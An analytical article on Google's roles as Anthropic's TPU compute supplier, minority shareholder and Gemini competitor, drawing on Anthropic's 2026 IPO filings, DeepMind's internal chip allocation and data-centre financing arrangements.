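# Google as Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor

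## Google's three roles and the contracts behind them

Anthropic, an American AI company founded in 2021, develops the Claude models. Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, develops the rival Gemini models. The two companies have done business together since 2023. Google now supplies Anthropic with computing power, owns about 13% of its shares and competes with it for customers.

Google DeepMind does AI research and builds Gemini. Google Cloud sells computing and software to outside customers, including Anthropic. Both rely on the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs with the chip maker Broadcom. Google uses TPUs itself, rents them out and now also sells them. AI companies call the capacity needed to train and run models "compute", and they often measure a data centre by the electric power it can draw, in gigawatts.

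Each pair of Google's roles can conflict. As a supplier, Google gains from renting Anthropic as many TPUs as possible, but as a competitor it has a reason to hold them back, because a chip that runs Claude cannot train Gemini at the same time. This opportunity cost is high while Google is short of chips. Google's shareholding also conflicts with its supply business, since high prices and rigid minimum payments help Google Cloud but reduce the profits of a company that Google partly owns. Its roles as competitor and investor conflict when Claude wins a customer from Gemini, because Google loses a sale while its Anthropic shares gain value.

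Anthropic acknowledged to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate", according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg calls the relationship "coopetition", cooperation between firms that also compete.

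Most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It became public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic amended it several times in November, and some of the figures changed.

### Google as supplier

In February 2023 Anthropic chose Google Cloud as a cloud provider, which gave it access to TPUs and Nvidia's graphics chips. The first very large deal followed in October 2025, when Anthropic secured up to one million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an expanded agreement with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity from 2027, according to the Reuters article *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*,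 published by KSL. By late May Anthropic put the amount at five gigawatts.

Google is one of several suppliers to Anthropic. In the same May statement, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud business, AWS, its primary cloud provider and training partner, and announced a deal with Amazon for up to five gigawatts. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and processors from Nvidia and AMD. It manages all of this capacity as "a single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus, as quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

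Anthropic obtains TPUs in two ways. It rents them from Google's cloud, where Google houses and runs the machines. It also leases TPU systems supplied by Broadcom, pays Broadcom the rent, and has to find a building, electricity and an operator for them. Anthropic calls this newer approach "Anthropic Direct", and its first such facility opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic commits to the building first and to the chips later. Google also supports this kind of construction by guaranteeing up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, according to Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*.

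Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will also accept up to $42 billion of notes (a form of debt) from Anthropic in place of cash for part of its rent. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. These terms appear in contracts that Anthropic filed with the S-1, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Separately, banks announced a $63 billion arrangement on 26 October under which a new special-purpose company will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. The first deliveries should come in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic*.

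#### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contract with Google Cloud dates from March 2026. In its October S-1, Anthropic put its minimum spending under the contract at about $114.5 billion, and a week later it raised the figure to about $121.3 billion. The companies kept amending the contract through October, which may explain the difference. The commitment runs from April 2026 to July 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Google the shortfall, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

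Anthropic's commitment adds a large and unusually firm amount to Google's backlog, the contracted sales it has not yet recorded as revenue. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates an average of about $16.5 billion a year, close to Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Google has to build, power and hand over the capacity before it receives the money.

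Anthropic's leases of Broadcom equipment come to $161.2 billion. A version of the prospectus that Reuters described on 1 October listed a five-year lease of TPU capacity at $125.2 billion, so this figure too grew quickly. Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU compute for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The cost depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver and on what terms, and Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual obligations.

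| Commitment | Supplier | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud minimum | Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Equipment leases | Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |
| Further TPU compute (estimate) | Google and others | $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 |
| Sum | | $407.5–432.5 billion | |

With the October figure for Google Cloud, the sum is $400.7 billion to $425.7 billion. With either figure, the sum measures how much Anthropic has committed to Google's chip design, but it overstates what Anthropic owes Google, because Broadcom collects the rent on its leases and Google is only one of the providers of the later capacity.

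These sums are hard to compare with Anthropic's total commitments because the published totals come from different sources. In October Anthropic left the space for its total blank, and journalists made their own estimates. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub lists $265.6 billion of minimum purchases at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and about $245 billion of obligations added afterwards. These add up to roughly $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the sum is unreliable. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November with about $895.4 billion. The increase from $800 billion is partly due to the change from outside estimates to the company's own count, so it does not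 show that Anthropic signed $95 billion of new contracts in one week.

Google Cloud's minimum is about 14% of the $895.4 billion. Adding the Broadcom leases brings the share to about 32%, if they still stood at $161.2 billion in November. Adding the estimate for 2028 to 2031 to both this sum and the total raises the share to around 40%. Some commitments in the total are much less binding than others. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI for Nvidia-based capacity could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either company may cancel on 90 days' notice once short initial periods end in early 2027, an option Anthropic does not have with Google.

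In May 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion on Google Cloud over five years. That would be $40 billion a year, well over twice the annual average under the $121.3 billion minimum disclosed in the S-1. Zinner points out that the S-1 doesn't establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements, and so declines to treat the filing as a correction. The May figure may have included spending above the minimum, or some of the later TPU capacity. The cloud minimum alone is far below $200 billion, but adding the 2028–2031 estimate brings the total above it. The $121.3 billion is the better figure to use because it comes from Anthropic and has a defined legal meaning.

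### Google as investor

Reporters in February 2023 put Google's first investment in Anthropic at about $300 million. In October 2023 Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, including $500 million up front, and in early 2025 it added another $1 billion. In March 2025 *The New York Times* found in court documents that Google owned 14% of Anthropic.

A much larger plan became public in April 2026. Google would buy $10 billion of Anthropic shares at a $350 billion valuation, and would invest up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. In May, Anthropic raised money at a $965 billion valuation, which made Google's price look low.

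The S-1 disclosed the terms. Google had agreed in March to buy about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares. Zinner describes a further facility of up to $20 billion that Anthropic can draw on until December 2030. Anthropic had drawn nothing from it by 30 June. Access depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with other companies and on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months, and Google may defer the revenue-based part. Anthropic told investors that it had historically exceeded the revenue targets, but it redacted the targets in the published contract.

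Rijo, writing about the same contracts, puts the funding that depends on revenue targets at $30 billion, in line with the April reports, whereas Zinner puts it at $20 billion. The difference may be money that Google had already paid. Lichtenberg says Google had invested about $23 billion before the public offering, but the purchases listed above add up to only a little over $13 billion. If the other $10 billion came out of the $30 billion, $20 billion would be left. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the dates of the payments remain unclear.

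The March agreement also gave Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, at the offering price. Any purchase would reduce the remaining facility by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use*. Google used the option in full in a $26 billion private share sale, in which Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom also took part. By Zinner's figures, that leaves Anthropic at most $10 billion to draw.

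Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, with trading due to start on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering of 1.127 billion shares and the private sale had both closed.

After these transactions, Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, according to the final prospectus. It has paid about $33 billion for about 1.77 billion shares, which are worth roughly $147 billion at the offering price of $83. The 13.7% projection that circulated in the days before the offering came from the 17 November filing and assumed a price of $74, at which Google's $10 billion would have bought 135 million shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*. At $83, the same money buys about 120 million.

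News reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and $147 billion is only about 10% of that. The gap is most likely because the valuation includes shares that do not exist yet, such as those employees may receive or Amazon may obtain by converting its loans. Google's percentage would fall as Anthropic issued those shares.

Google holds Class N stock, which Anthropic issues mainly to business partners. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes these shares as having the same economic rights as ordinary ones but no votes, except where the law requires them. The agreements also cap Google's ownership at 14.99%, although Google can waive the cap. Any investment that would take Google over the cap stays in Anthropic as an interest-free loan.

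### Google as competitor

Claude and Gemini are both general-purpose models, and Google offers Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. Google Cloud also sells access to Claude through Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, where customers can choose either Claude or Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft resell Claude through their own platforms.

In these sales Anthropic has a direct contract with the customer, but the cloud company bills them, collects the payment and passes it on to Anthropic minus a fee. Google therefore earns money whichever model the customer picks, keeping all the revenue from a Gemini sale and the fee from a Claude sale. It may also benefit from a Claude sale if Anthropic needs more TPUs to serve the customer.

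Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 the share was about 44% (about $14.6 billion of $33.2 billion), down from 48% in the same months of 2025. These figures cover all three cloud companies, so Google Cloud's share is smaller. Anthropic's fees to the three companies rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Lichtenberg cites.

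Reselling Claude also gives Google information about a rival. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies gain "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate", and that what they learn about its operations could help their competing products. It added that they may prioritize their own compute needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Google is also a Claude customer. Zinner notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products.

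## How Google divides its chips between DeepMind and outside customers

Google cannot quickly make more chips when demand rises. It designs its own TPUs and builds its own data centres, so Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, plans capacity two to three years ahead. He said in an interview that the computing power Google had in October 2026 followed from decisions he made in 2024 (quoted in Dominguez, 2026, *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*). Until new capacity arrives, DeepMind, Google's own products and Google Cloud's customers have to share the capacity Google already has.

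In a shortage, giving a chip to a researcher costs Google the price a customer would have paid for it. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, which sells chip and AI research to investors, estimates that Google gets about $35 billion for each gigawatt of TPU systems it sells. A Morgan Stanley forecast in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* implies about $26 billion. Both put Google's margin at around 30%. If Google could order more TPUs at will, an extra gigawatt for DeepMind would therefore cost it roughly 70% of the sale price. When supply is fixed, it costs the full price, because Google has to turn a buyer away. A better Gemini may earn back more than that, but Google knows what the customer is offering and can't know in advance what Gemini will earn.

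### From an internal market to a queue

Google once used a market to divide chips among some of its researchers. At Google Brain, one of the two labs that Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023, each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and the price moved with demand. Two former researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described the system to Bloomberg in May 2026, in an article that The Star republished as *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*. Goldie said colleagues pooled their credits and spent those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. The price reflected how much other researchers valued a chip, but because credits were not money, Google could not use it to tell whether the chip was worth more to Brain or to a paying customer.

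The other lab, the original DeepMind, was more top-down, and since the merger access to chips has depended more on a project's priority. Google still keeps a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but Dai said it runs short whenever the company trains a large model. He said one such training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want more chips now often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini.

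Dai's own project did not fit that pattern. In 2025 he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning, but it could not answer. He wanted to work on this weakness in visual reasoning, concluded that he would not get enough computing power at Google, and left to found a startup, Elorian.

CNBC reported in August 2026 that many researchers were frustrated by limited access to TPUs while Google Cloud sold the same chips to Anthropic, whose models they were supposed to beat. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, a source told CNBC that Google allocates capacity years in advance among research teams, products and cloud customers, but that priorities can shift with little notice.

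### Pichai's rule

Google denies that it leaves DeepMind short of chips. On the *Big Technology Podcast* on 20 October 2026, Pichai said that Google allocates computing power first to DeepMind's research and its development of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and then plans for its other businesses. Dominguez quotes him calling enough computing power for the frontier "non-negotiable". Pichai also said that Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" to keep to this order, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). A new customer asking for capacity in 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get.

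龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a longer Chinese-language account of the interview, includes a remark that fits the researchers' complaints better. Pichai said that some scarcity is good even for AI researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient algorithms.

Pichai did not say how much revenue Google gives up or how much of its capacity goes to research, so outsiders cannot check the rule. Priority access to chips does not guarantee getting most of them. In April 2026 he said half of Google's capital spending was going towards Google Cloud, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. Google has pledged to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, so Cloud's half could be about $100 billion.

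Pichai and the former researchers can both be right if "frontier" mainly means Gemini. Google would then supply Gemini's big training runs first, followed by customers with signed contracts and products that people use every day, and exploratory research would get whatever was left. Dai's account of 2024 fits this order, since the projects stopped to make room for one of Google's own training runs. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* also concludes that Google can put the frontier first and still leave some researchers waiting. Pichai's and the researchers' accounts would contradict each other only if sales to outsiders left Gemini short of chips.

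### SemiAnalysis's case that Cloud won

Kan and colleagues argue that Gemini and Google Cloud used to compete for chips, and that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has won. They estimate that more than 20% of all TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 are being sold directly to Anthropic. That excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents from Google Cloud, and the many more that Google has promised to rent to Anthropic and Meta. Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, are said to rent out spare capacity on terms that let them take it back for their own researchers.

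They also compare Gemini's revenue with Google Cloud's. They estimate that Gemini was bringing in $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of 2027, they expect Google Cloud to be earning over $73 billion a year from renting computing power and AI services to outside AI companies, plus $120 billion from TPU sales. The comparison is uneven because it sets Gemini's revenue in 2026 against a forecast for Cloud a year and a half later, and mixes yearly income with one-time equipment sales. Google also uses Gemini throughout its business, so the model's own sales probably understate its value to the company.

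Morgan Stanley's forecast gives some support to the forecast of TPU sales. At $35 billion per gigawatt, $120 billion would buy about 3.4 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.5 gigawatts, with 0.3 in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 in 2027. But the 20% share also depends on how many TPUs Google makes in total, which SemiAnalysis estimates using a model it sells to subscribers.

Kan and colleagues wrote two days after DeepMind's leadership changed, and they took the change as proof that Cloud had won. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced it on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and now reports directly to Pichai. The same day, news broke that Jeff Dean, Google's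 chief scientist, was leaving with three senior colleagues to found a startup, Discovery Loop.

Two other reports explain the change without mentioning a dispute with Google Cloud over chips. Semafor reported that Hassabis had handed daily operations to Kavukcuoglu about a year earlier because he found management unfulfilling. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Google wanted its AI leaders in one place because the split between London and California had complicated decisions since the 2023 merger.

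### Do researchers lack chips?

The evidence that some do is good. Several former researchers have said so under their own names, CNBC's sources agree, and Pichai has said that Google is "compute constrained in the near term". The named former researchers have a stake in the matter, since most of them left to found startups and now need to recruit other researchers. Their experience is also mostly from 2025 or earlier.

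When Goldie was about to leave, Google offered her more computing power to stay, which suggests that it could find chips for people it wanted to keep despite the shortage. She left anyway and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million and, she said, obtained about as much computing power as Google had offered. She was also glad that she no longer had to ask "10 layers above me for permission".

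The evidence therefore suggests that DeepMind researchers lack chips for exploratory work that managers do not expect to improve Gemini soon, but it does not establish a general shortage at the lab.

### Are outside sales the cause?

Pichai accepts that Google trades off DeepMind's chip supply against Cloud sales. Several facts suggest that outside sales are only part of the reason researchers have to queue for chips, although The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* attributes the queue directly to the deals with Anthropic and Meta.

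A training run inside Google caused the best-documented shortage, the pause in 2024, which came before Anthropic's first very large TPU deal in October 2025. Direct sales of TPU systems began too late to explain much of the trouble in the first half of 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates these sales at about $1.2 billion in the second quarter. At its estimated price of $35 billion per gigawatt, that is about 34 megawatts, a small fraction of the gigawatt or more that Anthropic was due to receive during 2026. If outside customers were reducing DeepMind's supply of chips at that time, they did so mainly by renting them, though direct sales will matter much more in 2027.

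Google's products use chips too. Users ran almost 25 trillion tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, through Gemini 4 Argon in its first 72 hours, and Pichai said Google was short of capacity while it served them. If Google lost Anthropic as a customer, the chips Anthropic had been using might go to a larger Gemini training run, to Gemini's users or to another Cloud customer before they reached someone like Dai.

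Outside orders can also increase supply if they come early enough. Google counts existing commitments and forecast demand when it plans Cloud's capacity, so a contract signed in 2026 can lead it to build more for 2028 or 2029. The most important unknown here is how much of Anthropic's capacity Google would not otherwise have built. Outside sales probably make the shortage worse, but nobody has shown that they are its main cause.

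### Has Gemini suffered?

Gemini was behind its rivals in the summer of 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 had outperformed them in late 2025, but that Google then promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and missed both that date and another in mid-July. By August, Google's strongest released model ranked below those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on the Intelligence Index, an overall measure of ability published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's "odds of reaching SOTA [state of the art] again have dropped to zero" and that Gemini 4 would not change this.

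The forecast failed within twelve weeks. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) returned Google to the top three labs, with a score equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's next model first in the world, although Google had released it only to selected users. By 18 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's newest model third. Google released Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, to the public immediately.

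Coding, Google's main weakness in the summer, also improved. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro by failing to prioritize it. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI on chat. In July, Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race*). In November, Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, against 58 for the best Claude models, and cost at most about half as much per task.

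This recovery fits the engineers' explanation better than SemiAnalysis's, because Google caught up after it turned its attention to coding, while still supplying Anthropic. But better allocation may also have helped. Another DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when a project underperforms, Google tends to respond with a reorganization and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Google may have moved chips to Gemini 4 in the same way, and having more chips might have let it finish the model sooner. The new leadership that took over in August deserves only part of the credit, because Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before the change.

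Bureaucracy is another plausible cause of the delays. Kan and colleagues themselves blame Google's slow and timid culture, which they think would persist through any change of leadership. That weakens their argument about chips, since a company that decides slowly could fall behind even with plenty of chips.

### Why researchers leave

Losing staff may do DeepMind more lasting harm than one late model. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks researchers through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 that ratio had fallen to about two to one. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure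 model AlphaFold, joined Anthropic in June, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed.

A shortage of chips explains some of these departures, including Dai's. But the current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mostly cited large offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, burnout, and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Some researchers also disliked stricter rules on publishing and the shift from open-ended science to products.

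In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest, and the deal prompted a group of London staff to seek union recognition. At least one employee, Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June. No one has linked the deal to Gemini's delays.

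## Why Google supplies and funds a rival

Google sells chips to Anthropic even while some of its own researchers wait for them. Business-school professors Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff popularized the term "coopetition" for this mix of cooperation and competition in their 1996 book *Co-opetition*. They argue that companies cooperate to create value and compete to divide it, often with the same partner. They call two companies competitors if customers value one's product less once they have the other's, and "complementors" if customers value it more. The test also applies to suppliers, so two companies are complementors if a supplier finds it more attractive to serve one when it also serves the other.

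By this test, Claude competes with Gemini, because a business that already pays for Claude has less use for Gemini. But Google and Anthropic are complementors in relation to TPU manufacturers, because Anthropic's orders make the production run larger.

Coopetition differs from collusion, in which rivals agree to compete less, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers. Google and Anthropic still compete for the same customers, although regulators have examined whether such partnerships weaken competition. Coopetition also differs from ordinary supply. Broadcom supplies Anthropic but sells no rival to Claude, so it loses nothing when Claude wins a customer from Gemini.

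### Kurian's case for selling to Anthropic

In April 2026 Stratechery asked Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, whether Google still won if Anthropic took deals from Gemini. Kurian said he did not see this as "a zero sum" and gave several reasons.

One reason is that Google sells its chips, models and security software separately, so it can earn money from customers who don't want Gemini. Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian said most large AI labs use some of this technology. When analysts asked him whether Anthropic was a partner or a foe, he said Google wanted "the maximum diversity of revenue" to fund its investment in models, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud CEO Kurian on AI model evolution* (2026). But Google usually receives less from a Claude sale than from a Gemini sale, because Anthropic spends much of its revenue on staff and on other suppliers' chips.

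Kurian also said that selling TPUs to others lowers Google's cost for the chips, because a larger buyer gets better terms from manufacturers. He gave no figures for the savings, which Anthropic may share. Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business* argues that TPUs are probably cheaper than Nvidia's chips, and that Anthropic's ability to use them may now be a significant advantage.

Kurian's other argument, that Google can sell spare capacity at night because people ask chatbots most of their questions during the day, is weaker. He said in the same interview that "there's always a shortage, there's never enough", and DeepMind's researchers could presumably use those hours. Anthropic's minimum commitment also goes far beyond spare capacity at night. Google has rented expensive capacity from other companies to serve its largest cloud customers. Pichai told investors that such a deal may cost a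 lot for a few months but pay off over a contract of several years. Stratechery concluded that the customer in question was "almost certainly Anthropic".

Finally, Kurian said that the income helps pay for Google's research. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth, but the main cloud platform still brought in the vast majority of revenue (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, 2026).

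More income should follow. Google Cloud's backlog grew from $155 billion in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) to $514 billion by the second quarter of 2026, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that Alphabet's whole revenue backlog was $567.7 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google Cloud equals about a fifth of that total.

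But the cloud business also needs a lot of cash. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $9.07 billion in the third quarter, according to 信報's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*. In June Google announced that it would raise $85 billion by issuing shares. Selling TPU systems for use in other companies' buildings reduces the need for cash, because Google doesn't have to pay for the buildings. These sales help DeepMind less, because it is short of chips more than money.

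### A stake as insurance

Commentators add a reason that Kurian did not give, which is that Google's Anthropic shares should rise in value if Claude beats Gemini, making up for some of the lost sales. Stratechery argues that Google can profit from AI through its existing products, through Gemini or by selling capacity to other labs, so it does not need to have the best model. Ojha's *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun* also argues that a supplier whose customer is growing this fast wants to own part of it as well as sell to it.

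Google's stake in Anthropic insures it against only a small part of what it could lose. The stake was worth about $147 billion at the offering price. When Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13.7% on 29 October, the company briefly lost almost $490 billion of market value, according to 信報. That implies a value of about $3.6 trillion before the fall, so the stake is worth around 4% of Alphabet. The stake also would not protect Google from a general fall in AI spending, which would hurt Gemini, Google Cloud and Anthropic together. And supplying Anthropic with chips makes Gemini more likely to fall behind.

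### What Google earns when a customer switches

Some of the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a customer moves $100 of spending from Gemini to Claude, and Anthropic spends $40 of it on Google compute. Google Cloud's operating margin in the third quarter was about 36% ($11.12 billion divided by $30.71 billion), so Google earns about $14.50 on the compute. If Anthropic makes an 11% profit on the $100, Google's 13.4% share of that profit is about $1.50.

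Google therefore gains $16 in total, so the switch is profitable only if the Gemini sale would have earned it less than that. At Google Cloud's average margin, the Gemini sale would have earned $36, and Google would lose $20 by the switch. Google does not publish a profit margin for Gemini.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, rounded to the nearest 50 cents:

| Assumption | Profit on compute | Share of Anthropic's result | Total |
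|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $14.50 | $1.50 | $16.00 |
| Google's margin on compute is 30% | $12.00 | $1.50 | $13.50 |
| Anthropic makes a 3.3% loss | $14.50 | –$0.50 | $14.00 |
| Anthropic spends $24 on Google compute | $8.50 | $1.50 | $10.00 |
| Another buyer would have taken the chips | $0 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

The 30% margin matches analysts' estimates for sales of TPU systems. The 3.3% loss is Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026, $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. The $24 is Anthropic's average minimum payment to Google Cloud, about $16.5 billion a year, for every $100 of annual revenue, taken as four times its third-quarter revenue.

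A shortage of chips changes the result most. If another customer is waiting for the same chips and would pay the same price, Google can earn the $14.50 without Anthropic. The customer's switch from Gemini to Claude also frees the chips that used to serve them, but Google could rent those out even if the customer had switched to OpenAI instead. Google also earns nothing extra on compute if Claude serves the new customer with capacity that Anthropic must pay for anyway under its minimum payments.

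The example leaves out two possible gains. Google collects a fee if the customer buys Claude through its cloud platform, and a lasting increase in Anthropic's sales could raise the value of Google's stake by much more than $1.50.

It also assumes that the customer would have stayed with Gemini if Google had refused to supply Anthropic. That is doubtful, because Anthropic also runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Nvidia. If the customer would have chosen Claude anyway, refusing would lose Google the $14.50 without saving the Gemini sale. This is the best argument for supplying a rival, but it is weaker in a chip shortage, when Google would have another buyer for its chips and Anthropic would have trouble replacing them.

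### Guarantees and borrowed money

Google also helps finance the data centres that house its chips. A developer has to convince lenders that its tenant will pay rent for ten years or more, and many AI companies are too young to offer that assurance. Google therefore promises to pay if the tenant stops paying.

The signed guarantees reached $48.0 billion at the end of September 2026, up from the $44 billion Google disclosed in July, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). Google has promised a further $27.7 billion, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI, a computing venture in which Google holds a minority stake alongside the investment firm Blackstone. Another $22.8 billion of guarantees mainly covers power equipment. Alphabet does not name the tenants, so outsiders can't tell how much of this support is for Anthropic.

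Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces five of the projects. Their owners borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic. Fluidstack, a cloud startup, rents the buildings, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. After a default at Lake Mariner, one of the sites, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or fund a payment towards the project's debt. In return for its guarantee, Google received rights to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

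Lenders charge data centres less interest when Google guarantees their rent. Data centres with these guarantees borrow at 7.1%, compared with 9.3% for those built around Nvidia's chips, according to *Financial Times* figures in Channel Insider's *Google Anchors $200 Billion AI Financing Push for Anthropic’s TPU Buildout* (2026). Google thus uses its good credit to win business from Nvidia, its main competitor in AI chips. Google's internal calculations show future TPU revenue far exceeding the cost of the guarantees, according to people familiar with the calculations cited by 张 in *谷歌表外担保規模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元*.

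A separate company, AI XPV Platform, finances the chips. It has arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages, with Blackstone and several banks also taking part. It uses the money to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Epoch AI explains that lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic's rent repays them. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Investors who lent the other $4.5 billion receive 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, partly because they are also repaid last.

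### Is the demand circular?

Critics call such arrangements "circular financing". Google invests in Anthropic, which can use the money to pay Google for compute. Google also guarantees leases that help Anthropic find space for more TPUs, and selling those TPUs adds to Google's revenue. Higher revenue and a larger backlog make it easier for Google to raise money to invest more. Critics object that orders can look like independent demand when the seller has helped pay for them.

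Ojha replies that the demand comes from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic had to limit use of its coding tool, Claude Code, because usage was growing faster than the company could add capacity. The figures support this. Google has put about $33 billion into Anthropic since 2023, while Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Google's money would cover only about 27% of Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum commitment to Google Cloud, even if Anthropic had saved all of it for that bill.

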